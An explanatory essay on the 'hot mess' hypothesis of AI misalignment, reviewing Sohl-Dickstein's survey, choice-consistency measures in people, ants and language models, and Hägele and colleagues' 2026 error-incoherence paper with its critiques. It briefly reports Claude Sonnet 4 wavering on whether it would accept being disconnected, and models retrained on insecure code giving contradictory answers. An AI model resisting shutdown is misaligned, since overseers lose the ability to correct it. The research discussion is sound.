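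Some entities will be recognizable no matter which details are removed. For example, raters would easily recognize the US Congress from a description of a two-chamber assembly that repeatedly comes close to running out of money. Raters could guess each entity's identity at the end of the survey, and the analysis could then exclude the records that most of them recognize.

A bolder version would use false labels, as Rosenthal did with his rats. One group of raters would read a neutrally worded record of an ant colony's week, labelled correctly, and another would read the same record labelled as the work of a delivery company. Since the behaviour is identical, any difference in judged coherence must come from the label. This would measure the effect of prior beliefs directly, though the researchers would have to tell participants about the deception afterwards.

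If the downward trend remained without the names, reputation couldn't explain it, though raters might still mistake complicated records for incoherent ones. If the trend disappeared, it might have come from the names, or the records might contain so little information that raters were guessing, which would hide a real trend. Checking how well raters agree about the nameless records would help distinguish these two explanations, because people who are guessing don't agree.

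### New raters, including artificial ones

Hägele and colleagues reused the original ranks in 2026 (with the coherence order reversed, so that a high number means incoherent), which leaves open how a new panel would answer. Language models would be the cheapest new panel, and one model could compare all 1,770 pairs under every wording in an afternoon. But language models are trained on what people have written about ants and Congress, so if the prompt includes the names, the ratings will probably reflect their reputations. A model trained since March 2023 may also have been trained on Sohl-Dickstein's post and the arguments about it, which makes it difficult to hide the hypothesis. And a thousand answers from one model are closer to one rater's opinion than to the opinions of a thousand raters.

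Artificial raters would be more useful for the experiment with false names. A person who has read a record once can't read it afresh under another label, so researchers need separate groups of people and must account for differences between them. A language model retains nothing between sessions unless someone supplies it, so researchers could give the same model the same record with the true name, a false name and no name, and compare its ratings. This would measure the model's priors rather than those of scientists, but it would show which records make the entity identifiable and which labels change the ratings most before anyone recruits 200 people.

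## Do direct measurements of consistency agree with the ratings?

Raters would be giving opinions even if they saw records with the names removed. Sohl-Dickstein thought it would be better to replace judgments of intelligence and coherence with measurable quantities, and he suggested several.

### The measures he proposed

Intelligence was the easier half. For machine-learning models he suggested training compute, which is the amount of calculation that went into training, or the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For people he suggested IQ, and for other animals the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain with the brain one would expect for its body size. The usual formula for mammals, with both masses in grams, is

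brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)).

A person with a 1,350-gram brain and a 65-kilogram body scores about 7, meaning the brain is about seven times as heavy as that of a typical mammal of the same body weight. Plants such as oak trees have no brain, so the comparison would exclude them.

He wrote that finding good measures of coherence "would be a major research contribution on its own". For models that do the same kind of task, he suggested measuring how much performance changes when researchers slightly alter the task or retrain the model from a different random seed. For living things and organizations, he suggested identifying the resource that limits the entity, such as sunlight or fixed nitrogen for a plant, food or time for an animal, and money or headcount for an organization. Researchers would then estimate the share of that resource that goes to activities not directly linked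 to survival and reproduction or, for an organization, to its mission. A larger share would indicate a less coherent entity.

Sohl-Dickstein admits that this involves many judgement calls. He doesn't know whether sexual signalling should count as directly linked to reproduction, whether learning and play should count as directly linked to survival, or how to classify the time an organization spends on fundraising. Such decisions can reverse a result. For example, one charity might have 60 people on relief work, 25 on fundraising and 15 on internal paperwork, while another has 70, 5 and 25. If fundraising serves the mission, the first charity spends 15% of its staff time off-mission and the second 25%. If it doesn't, the figures are 40% and 30%, and the second charity counts as more coherent. He hoped the effect would be large enough to hold whichever choices were made, and wanted researchers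 to check.

The budget measure also assigns goals to entities instead of discovering them. A woman who has no children and spends forty years restoring cathedrals would count as highly incoherent, even though none of her activities conflict. Humans would rank near the bottom almost by definition, because so much of what they do serves neither survival nor reproduction. The measure also misses conflict within a mission. A hospital whose two pharmacies keep cancelling each other's orders would look perfectly coherent, because all its staff time goes to its mission.

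### Testing choices against each other

Economists measure choice consistency, or how closely one fixed utility function can explain a set of observed choices. This doesn't require deciding in advance what the chooser wants.

Suppose a shopper has €5 a day to spend on apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs €1 and a pear €2, and she buys one apple and two pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one pear. Each day she spends all €5, but the other day's basket would have cost only €4.

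On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and had a euro left for more fruit. If she prefers more fruit to less, Monday's basket must have the higher utility. By the same reasoning, her choice on Tuesday means that Tuesday's basket has the higher utility, so no utility function fits both choices. Without the assumption that she prefers more to less, a function that gives every basket zero would fit both.

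Contradictions can also run through a chain of several baskets. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a set of choices contains no contradictions of any length, some utility function that rises with quantity explains all of them. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if an AI model's choices contain no such contradictions, no further test of those choices could show the model to be inconsistent, and that nobody has to supply correct answers to run the test.

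Most real choosers contradict themselves at least once, so Afriat also devised an index of how serious the contradictions are. We count a basket as rejected only if it cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the chooser spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear, so a perfectly consistent chooser scores 1. The shopper spent €5 each day and could have bought the other basket for €4. If *e* is 0.9, the limit is €4.50, and each basket still counts as clearly worse than the other. If *e* is 0.8, the limit is €4, and the contradiction disappears because the two baskets can be equally good. Her index is therefore 0.8.

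*On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) questions the common interpretation that this shopper wastes a fifth of her money, and shows that a person with less stable preferences can get the better score. A dealer who bought each basket on the day it cost €4, and sold it to her on the day she was paying €5 for it, would make €2 from her €10. But the index depends only on the worst contradiction, which is one reason to be careful with that interpretation. Someone who makes a single mistake like the shopper's scores 0.8, while someone who makes ten separate mistakes, each worth 0.95 on its own, still scores 0.95.

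### People

Afriat's index can be used to test whether more intelligent people choose more consistently. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave 25 choices each over the internet to 1,182 adults, recruited at random from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each round, participants divided points between two accounts, and a point usually cost more in one account than in the other. The computer then picked one account with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it paid participants for one of the 25 rounds, at €0.25 a point. A cautious person who balanced the accounts and a bold one who put most of their points in the cheaper account could both be perfectly consistent.

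In the 2013 working paper, Choi and colleagues report an average index of 0.881. Participants with more education or higher incomes scored about three percentage points above the others, and older participants scored about five points below younger ones. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though each made 50 choices and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

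Of the Dutch participants, 467 had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Scores on this test correlate with scores on longer tests of general ability. The correlation between participants' test scores and Afriat's index was 0.193, with a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.28. Choi and colleagues compare this with a correlation of about 0.22 that Burks and colleagues found in 2009 between IQ and a simpler kind of consistency in choices about risk and delay.

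More intelligent people chose more consistently, which is the opposite of what the hot mess hypothesis predicts. The relationship is weak, though, since a correlation of 0.193 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in consistency.

Scores on the consistency index may partly reflect skill with numbers. Choi and colleagues list miscalculated payoffs and badly executed choices among the causes of inconsistency, and someone good at arithmetic will make fewer such errors even if their goals are no steadier. But the index also seems to measure something that matters outside the experiment. Among households with similar incomes, education and occupations, those whose finances were managed by someone who chose more consistently were wealthier, by 15 to 19% for each standard deviation of the index. Controlling for scores on the reflection test reduced this difference only somewhat.

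A high score doesn't imply good judgement either. Someone who puts every point into the left-hand account, even when it is the more expensive one, scores a perfect 1, because their choices maximize a utility function that counts only left-hand points. This is a mistake, since both accounts were equally likely to pay. When Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, which penalizes favouring one account for no reason, the average score fell to 0.733.

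### Ants and other animals

An argument from psychology fits the survey's ratings of people and other species. Humans often violate the axioms of rational choice, while other animals largely obey them, perhaps because this is easier with a simpler mind.

One proposed reason is that people respond to context. A dinner guest may take a slice of cake when two are left but not when only one is, which seems inconsistent. People also care about what an act stands for. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse insulting offers, whereas chimpanzees in one version of the game seemed indifferent to fairness and took what they could get. Finally, people have wishes about their own wishes. A smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke may buy a packet in the morning and throw it away at night.

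Only the smoker is inconsistent. The guest consistently follows a rule of politeness, which the description "cake or no cake" leaves out, and the player who refuses €1 is inconsistent only if we assume that players want nothing but money. So part of the difference between humans and other animals comes from how observers describe the options. The raters faced the same difficulty with crows and sloths.

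Other animals also violate the axioms. In experiments, honeybees and gray jays changed their choice between two options when the other available options changed. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* explains that animals from insects to primates choose by comparing options with each other, which is useful but can produce "economically irrational" behaviour. The research it cites for this includes work on slime moulds, which have no nervous system, so an organism evidently doesn't need to be clever to be inconsistent.

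Researchers can give the same decision to a single house-hunting ant and to a whole colony, which makes for an unusually clean comparison. For example, one possible nest might be darker and another might have a narrower entrance, both features that the ants value. A third nest that is as dark as the first but has a much wider entrance is worse than the first in one way and better in none, so adding it shouldn't affect the choice between the original two. Economists call such an option a decoy. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* reviews experiments in which single ants were susceptible to decoys and to choice overload, the trouble caused by having too many options, while colonies were susceptible to neither.

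A simple model can explain the colony's consistency. Each scout judges a nest against her own standard, accepts or rejects it, and recruits nestmates if she accepts. Most scouts never compare two nests, so a decoy can't change their opinion of the other sites. Consistent with this, *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* found that with two nests available instead of one, single ants took longer to decide, but colonies decided faster. Colonies can also weigh several features of a nest at once and add up the results, which *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes as difficult even for humans.

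Colonies are also better than single ants at telling nests apart when the difference is hard to perceive, though worse when it is easy. So on hard problems, the colony is both more capable and more consistent than a single ant. This goes against the hot mess hypothesis, but it covers only one kind of decision in a few related species.

### Organizations

Human groups can go the other way. Suppose three directors are deciding what their company should build next:

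- The first prefers a factory to a shop and a shop to a warehouse.
- The second prefers a shop to a warehouse and a warehouse to a factory.
- The third prefers a warehouse to a factory and a factory to a shop.

All three board members have consistent preferences. But if they vote on two options at a time, the factory beats the shop, the shop beats the warehouse, and the warehouse beats the factory, each by two votes to one. Whichever plan the board adopts, a majority would prefer another. A legislature such as the US Congress can get stuck in the same kind of cycle even if every member's preferences are consistent.

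Having many parts therefore doesn't determine whether a group is coherent. Ants that judge one nest at a time and recruit others can be more consistent together than alone, while directors who vote on pairs of options can be less consistent. This is reason to doubt that size or intelligence alone decides how coherent an organization is, but it doesn't show which outcome is more common.

To find out, researchers would need data from real organizations. Sohl-Dickstein suggested his budget measure for them but didn't collect any figures. Afriat's test might be easier to apply, because hospitals and ministries keep records of what they bought and at what price. Researchers would still have to interpret the results carefully, since a hospital that buys more masks during an epidemic may look inconsistent when it is responding to a change that the price list doesn't show.

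### Language models on ordinary choices

Language models are convenient subjects because they can answer thousands of questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They varied the order of the two options and then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

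Three comparisons have eight possible results (2 × 2 × 2), two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of triples. Models with higher scores on a broad test of knowledge produced fewer cycles, and a fitted utility function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

These models only had to state their preferences, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the task they chose, such as answering one of two questions from Quora. The more capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of -0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle.

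Part of this trend arises because some models strongly favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, which creates cycles by itself. Without the six most affected models, the correlation for the Quora questions weakened to -0.60, and the rank correlation, at -0.43, was no longer statistically significant. For a second set of tasks, taken from real occupations, the same exclusion left a correlation of only -0.25 among 13 models, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because a preference that depends on the order of the options is incoherent whatever its cause. That is fair, but it means that some of the improvement is a reduction in the effect of option order.

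Models have also done well on tests from economics. Andrews reports an experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four kinds of decision. It averaged above 0.997 on Afriat's index in each kind, better than human subjects in comparable experiments. However, the experiment used only two goods and fairly few budgets, so the model had limited opportunity to contradict itself. Buchanan and Foster, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), also found few cycles in models' economic choices, but they distinguish this from whether models ignore features that should make no economic difference.

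### Harder tests

Philosophers have long objected that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took statements from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote stronger and weaker versions of each to form seven-step ladders. In an invented example, a ladder might start with a slightly less dirty river and end with one clean enough to drink from. A model that prefers the slightly cleaner river to a new library should also prefer the drinkable one to the library.

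Ajayi and colleagues used 100 ladders of seven statements, each better than the one below it. They had models compare every statement on each ladder with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, and checked whether the model chose the ladder's statement at least as often at every step up. Across 16 model configurations, this was true for an average of only 59.5% of the combinations of ladder and comparison statement, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so they had understood which was better.

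Larger models weren't reliably more coherent by this measure. The three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show this, and they also show a large benefit from reasoning, which means letting a model write out its thoughts before it answers:

| Model | Curves without a dip, reasoning off | Curves without a dip, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
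| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model from Meta, reached 60.0%, slightly more than the largest GPT-5.4 model did even with reasoning. Reasoning helped five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without it. Andrews cites a similar result by Tak and colleagues, who found that models often violate the axioms for choices under uncertainty but do so less when they reason longer.

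The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in a curve counts as a failure. If each of the six steps up a ladder independently had an 8% chance of a dip, about 60% of curves would pass (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). An average pass rate of 59.5% could therefore occur even if choices went the right way at more than nine steps in ten. The lack of steady improvement with model size is more informative than the low average, though the evidence for it comes mainly from one family of three models. Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which may make the small ones more consistent.

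In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between the same outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, tied with one other model as the most sensitive at 70%, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive at 44%.

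Claude's and Llama's preferences shifted by about the same amount between contexts, with the average outcome moving 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. More of Claude's shifts were statistically significant, probably because its choices within a context were steadier, which made real changes easier to detect. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the hot mess hypothesis than it seems, though it still looks like the best from the preference studies. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equivalent to a human life, and these do favour the hypothesis. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across contexts was 3.7 times the lowest for Claude and 1.7 times for Llama.

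It is also unclear whether any of these preferences guide what models do. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility a little over 60% of the time, more often than smaller models did. In Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, but offering models outcomes they supposedly preferred didn't reliably make them work harder. A model may therefore rank outcomes consistently without pursuing the ones it ranks highest.

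### When varied answers are not incoherent

A model's answers can also vary for a harmless reason, similar to the three directors' voting problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model may answer from one consistent ranking on some occasions and from another on others. Pooling the answers then produces cycles that neither ranking contains. Each conversation makes sense by itself, but the usual argument about superintelligence requires a model to pursue one fixed goal across conversations, and a model that switches rankings doesn't do that.

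Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, name two further causes, ambiguity and indifference. A model may read an unclear question differently each time, or may not care which of two countries it picks and have to pick one. They wrote 175 short questions that are clear and that either have high stakes or have an obviously desirable answer, and put each to a model 20 times. A second model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If *p* is the share of answers in a position, the spread is

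H = −Σ *p* × ln(*p*),

and *e*^H, where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms, gives the effective number of positions. When all 20 answers agree, that number is 1. When 19 agree and one contradicts them it is about 1.2, and when they split ten to ten it is 2.

Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 1.06 effective positions. Models that researchers had retrained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, did much worse, and the worst had more than twice as many. One of these retrained models gave five incompatible answers when asked who it was. The two least coherent also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, but most of the others lost coherence without losing any mathematical skill.

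Graham and colleagues designed their questions to catch only glaring contradictions, so they don't claim to have shown that leading models are coherent. They describe the relationship between coherence and capability as disputed, partly because Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies between attempts, grew with scale.

### Comparing the results with the ratings

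The measurements of living creatures partly support the raters, who considered an ant more coherent than a person. Ant colonies resist decoy options, but people and single ants fall for them, so the support depends on whether the raters pictured a colony or one insect. None of these experiments gave many species the same test, so they can't confirm or rule out a trend from oak trees through sloths to humans.

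Among people alone, the measurements contradict both the hypothesis and the ratings. Sohl-Dickstein reports that humans ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, although one reader thought these rankings gave his hypothesis little support. The Dutch experiment, which tested ordinary adults instead of famous people, found a weak tendency for more intelligent people to be more consistent.

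This section has no direct measurements of organizations to compare with the raters' views, only a proposed method and the theory of voting. That theory makes it plausible that Congress ranks near the bottom, but it would also make a high rank plausible for an organization with better rules.

For machine-learning models, most preference tests show the opposite trend from the ratings, and the harder tests show no steady trend. However, the tests and the ratings cover few of the same models. The raters compared different kinds of program, while the preference studies compare stronger and weaker versions of one kind. Of the models that readers of the survey mention, only GPT-3 could have answered a preference question. A linear classifier has no preferences to elicit, and AlphaGo can only choose moves in Go.

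The raters also thought that models were about as incoherent as humans, whereas GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on Afriat's index. In one respect this fits the hot mess hypothesis, since GPT-3.5 was less intelligent than the people it outscored. But a one-line program that always spends half its budget on each good would get a perfect score of 1.

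## How was the survey reused in 2026, and does the new measure test the same thing?

In January 2026, almost three years after Sohl-Dickstein's survey, Hägele and colleagues published a paper that presents the survey's results next to their own experiments on language models. They measured the consistency of the models' errors rather than of their preferences. They asked a model the same question at least thirty times and calculated how much of its error came from repeating one mistake and how much from giving different answers.

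### The survey's place in the paper

The survey comes last in the paper's list of tasks, after four kinds of experiment on AI models. Its results also fill the middle panel of a figure titled "Larger and more intelligent systems are often more incoherent". The left panel shows how a family of language models behaves as they get larger, and the right panel shows the same for small models trained on a toy problem. An appendix reprints both survey questions word for word, and the figure's caption calls the rankings subjective, so a careful reader can tell what the middle panel shows.

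In 2023 the points sloped downward because a high rank meant "coherent". Hägele and colleagues reversed the coherence ranks. With sixty entities, a rank *r* becomes 61 − *r*, so an average coherence rank of 45 becomes an average incoherence rank of 16. The error bars keep their length, and a correlation of −0.6 would become +0.6. The reversal is arithmetically harmless, and it makes the survey's trend rise like the one in the right panel.

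The new label is harder to defend. The appendix calls the reversed ranks "error-incoherence", the paper's name for a quantity calculated from a model's mistakes. But the raters answered a question about utility functions, consistent goals and self-undermining behaviour. They were not asked to estimate how much of an entity's error is repeated and how much varies.

### How error-incoherence works

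The measure requires a task with a known right answer, so that one can divide a model's error into bias, the consistent miss, and variance, the scatter between attempts. If the target itself contains no mistakes,

error = bias² + variance.

To score a model on a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variance over all the questions and divide by the total error:

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error.

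A score of 0 means that the model's errors are the same on every attempt. A score of 1 means that its average answer is exactly right and all of its error is scatter. The score doesn't depend on how large the error is, as two invented models show:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
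| Model B, averaging six answers | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

Model B has less bias and less variance than Model A, and a fifth of the total error, but its error-incoherence is three times as high. The last row shows the result of averaging six of B's answers and treating the average as one answer. Averaging divides the variance by six but doesn't change the bias, so the error-incoherence drops by more than half even though the model is the same. Hägele and colleagues observed this effect when they averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI.

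For a single test that a model either passes or fails, the formula makes error-incoherence equal to the pass rate. In SWE-bench, one of the paper's benchmarks, models repair real software, and small automatic checks called unit tests show whether the repair works. Let *p* be the share of attempts that pass a particular test. The squared bias is then (1 − *p*)², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the error is 1 − *p*. Dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*. A model that passes in nine attempts out of ten therefore scores 0.9, even if every failed attempt contains the same bug.

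Multiple-choice questions can produce equally odd results. The main measure for these questions uses logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to each option. A version with squared differences is easier to work out by hand, and Hägele and colleagues report that the two behave alike. Under the squared version, a model that always picks at random among three wrong answers scores 0.33. A model that is right 90% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer scores 0.9, although most people would call the first model messier.

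### What the experiments found

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which anyone can download. Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, so these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

The clearest result from Hägele and colleagues is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model typically reasoned about for longer. This held for GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), for safety questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected, and for SWE-bench, where they measured length by counting actions. In the most vivid example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about disconnection on almost every attempt, but the researchers chose that question because its variance was among the highest. They also left out sets of multiple-choice safety questions that showed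 no noticeable trend, so the result is less universal for those questions than the abstract's phrase "across all tasks" implies.

One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, thought this result was trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But a model can make more mistakes without a larger share of them varying between attempts. A hard question can have a tempting wrong answer that a model picks every time, which adds bias. In the GPQA results, bias and variance both grew with reasoning length, and variance grew faster. The link between the score and the pass rate can't explain the result either, since models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer.

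To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence. Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because a model with more room to think can go back and correct itself.

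A second LessWrong critique suggested that the halves might differ because a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long argument can be found for almost any of them. Suppose the right answer is A, and short attempts end at A half the time and at B half the time. Long attempts also end at A half the time, but end at C and D a quarter of the time each. Both halves are 50% accurate, yet under the squared version the short attempts score 0.5 and the long ones 0.625. The difference would come from the question, not from models becoming less coherent as they reason. This objection seems sound, and the experiment can't rule it out. The correlation still holds, but its cause is uncertain.

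Even a fully convincing result about length would have little direct bearing on the survey. The raters compared more intelligent entities with less intelligent ones, whereas this experiment compares a model with itself on different questions or attempts. The closest counterpart to the survey is the comparison of small and large models from one family, and there the results are mixed:

- On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest group it stayed level or rose, but Hägele and colleagues call that rise noisy.
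- Google's Gemma 3 models also showed a rise on the hardest MMLU questions, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not.
- In the toy problem, error-incoherence rose with size.

For the toy problem, Hägele and colleagues trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate a simple program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by taking small steps downhill. They then let each model take 2,048 steps on its own. Larger models had less bias, meaning that their average end point was closer to the lowest point, but the scatter of their end points shrank more slowly than the bias as models grew. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learn the right objective before they learn to reach it reliably.

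### The objections and the replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong contributor RobertM accepts the result about length but disputes nearly everything the paper builds on it. RobertM's main complaint is that the paper names a technical quantity after an everyday property and then draws conclusions about the everyday property. In ordinary English, an incoherent person contradicts themselves or has no consistent aim. RobertM imagines a model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand. It is rarely wrong, but nearly all of its small error is variance, so its error-incoherence is almost 1. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent.

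Sohl-Dickstein agreed with RobertM about the broken model, but disagreed that the same was true of a rock. Sohl-Dickstein wrote that a rock's score is undefined until someone specifies a training objective and a way to compare what the rock does with what that objective requires.

Another reader recalled the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, which warned researchers against naming part of their software after a human ability and then treating discoveries about the software as discoveries about the ability. Yet another pointed out that varied behaviour is sometimes ideal. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a strong opponent is to choose each move at random with equal probability. A perfect player's moves have zero bias compared with that ideal mix, but every single move differs from the mix, so the player gets the maximum score of 1.

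Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts that models' answers vary more on harder tasks but thinks the measurements don't justify the word "incoherence". She is more concerned about a third kind of failure, in which a model's answers stay consistent with one another but gradually move away from the truth. She founded a company to detect this, so she has an interest in the argument. The measure can detect such drift if someone retests the model against up-to-date answers, because the drift would then appear as bias. But in many real uses nobody has a list of correct answers, so the measure can't be calculated and her objection holds.

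One of the paper's authors conceded much of this in the LessWrong discussion, writing that the term "coherence" had confused people and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The paper hadn't studied how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single transcript are related, though "coherence" could mean either. The second meaning matters for the survey because a model that wrote the same self-contradictory business plan on every attempt would have an error-incoherence of 0, but a rater who read the plan would probably call it a hot mess.

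In a separate reply, Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the blog post that accompanied the paper, which he said the team had put together much more hastily than the paper, but he defended the paper. He trusts simple definitions that researchers can turn into measurements, and regular trends in those measurements as models grow, more than thought experiments about superintelligence. Trends in models' overall error have often held from toy systems to capable ones, and he expects the same of trends in the components of that error.

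Error-incoherence is worth measuring because it has a precise definition, which lets other researchers repeat the experiment and show if the prediction is wrong. The survey's raters had no such definition, and one written in 2026 can't make their earlier answers more precise, which is a reason to leave the survey out of the comparison.

The abstract states that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", which RobertM called technically true but selective. RobertM thought most of the experiments showed that coherence either stayed the same or improved with size. On RobertM's reading, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions, and the rises for Qwen3 looked like noise. RobertM first wrote that coherence increased in almost every experiment, but softened this claim after another reader, David Johnston, objected.

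Sohl-Dickstein answered that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments. He pointed to the three-panel figure, where two of the settings show a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. But one of those two is the survey, which recorded the opinions of eleven people in 2023. Without it, the figure contains one mixed result from real language models and one clear result from toy models, so the balance of evidence on what happens when language models get larger depends on the survey.

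RobertM also doubted the toy result, arguing that the small models had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path downhill, not because they were heading for a different destination. Sohl-Dickstein found this distinction between ability and propensity confusing, and Johnston thought the experiment was at least some evidence that models learn the right target first. RobertM's point is stronger than these replies suggest, because Hägele and colleagues report that the smaller models eventually lose the path and stagnate, which reduces their variance. A model in this experiment can therefore get a lower incoherence score by getting stuck, which few people would call pursuing a goal more coherently.

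They also disagreed about why anyone should expect incoherence. The paper restates Sohl-Dickstein's argument from complexity in mathematical form, and RobertM had Claude Opus 4.5 write the rebuttal. The rebuttal is that systems able to produce grammatical English are just as rare as systems that optimize one fixed objective, yet training finds them. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this and said it was his point, since every useful property takes hard work to instil. But if every property is equally rare, the argument gives no reason to expect coherence to arrive later than the others.

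RobertM considered it "unserious" to report the survey beside the experiments as a separate line of evidence. He thought a comment by gwern in the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* sufficiently answered the original post. "Unserious" is harsh for a paper that reprints the survey's questions and describes its raters' judgments as subjective. The criticism fits the figure better, because readers who look only at the three panels will assume they show the same property.

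### What the authors changed

The abstract by Hägele and colleagues on ICLR's website still uses the older wording, in which "an AI's incoherence" is the fraction of its error that comes from variance, and models become more incoherent when they reason for longer. The current version of the paper calls the quantity "error-incoherence" and describes the models' failures, rather than the models, as becoming more incoherent. This is an improvement because the experiments measured only how models fail, not how consistently they behave when they succeed.

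Hägele and colleagues revised the blog post too. Its heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" had used Sohl-Dickstein's word for behaviour much more coherent than any human's. They narrowed the heading to the claim that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. In the edited post, they also describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

The renaming made the description of the survey less accurate. "Incoherence" was at least a fair name for the opposite of what the raters had ranked, and the current paper still uses it in the caption of the three-panel figure. Elsewhere, though, the paper calls the same ranks judgments of "error-incoherence", a more precise term that is wrong for these data. The blog post correctly says that experts judged more intelligent AI systems to be "less coherent". But it also says that the new work takes the hypothesis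 "from survey data to empirical measurement", as though the experiments had measured what the raters judged.

### Can the survey and the experiments support each other?

Two methods can corroborate each other if they measure the same property and are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. For example, a thermometer and a person's shivering both indicate that a room is cold. The survey and the experiments have quite different weaknesses, but there is little reason to think they measure the same property.

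The two experimental panels use the formula in reasonable ways but measure different kinds of variance, and the survey panel between them contains opinions. On MMLU, the variance is the scatter between repeated answers to the same question. In the toy problem, the models always choose the most likely next symbol, so a model that starts twice from the same place takes the same path. The variance there is the scatter of the end points a model reaches from 4,096 different starting places.

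We can also try applying error-incoherence to the entities in the survey. A linear classifier and ResNet-18 each give the same label every time they see the same picture, so their variance and their scores are 0, however often they are wrong. GPT-3's score would depend on how randomly it is set to pick words, and would be about 0 with the randomness turned off. The measure might therefore rate the simple image classifiers as more coherent than GPT-3, as the hot mess hypothesis predicts, but only because people usually run GPT-3 with some randomness.

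Most of the other entities have no score because, as with the rock, someone would first have to specify what an oak tree or the US Congress is supposed to achieve. The two parties would specify different goals for Congress. People have goals, but their scores can still differ from a sensible rater's judgment. The person who keeps making and breaking the same promise would seem a hot mess to most raters, but the failure is perfectly regular, so it counts as bias and the person's error-incoherence is 0.

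The most promising link between the survey and the new measure is that intelligent entities take on longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues suggest that small deviations accumulate over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. A person planning a career takes far more steps than an ant carrying a leaf home, so the raters may have noticed the accumulated disorder. In his reply, Sohl-Dickstein similarly expects the errors of smarter AI models to become less consistent overall, because people will give them longer tasks and greater intelligence doesn't consistently reduce error-incoherence on a fixed task.

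That may well be right about AI, but it is a different claim from the one the rankings were meant to test. It implies an entity's coherence depends on the length of its task, so a person answering the door should be more coherent than an ant on a long foraging trip. The survey can't test this, because the raters ranked each entity once, without any task in mind.

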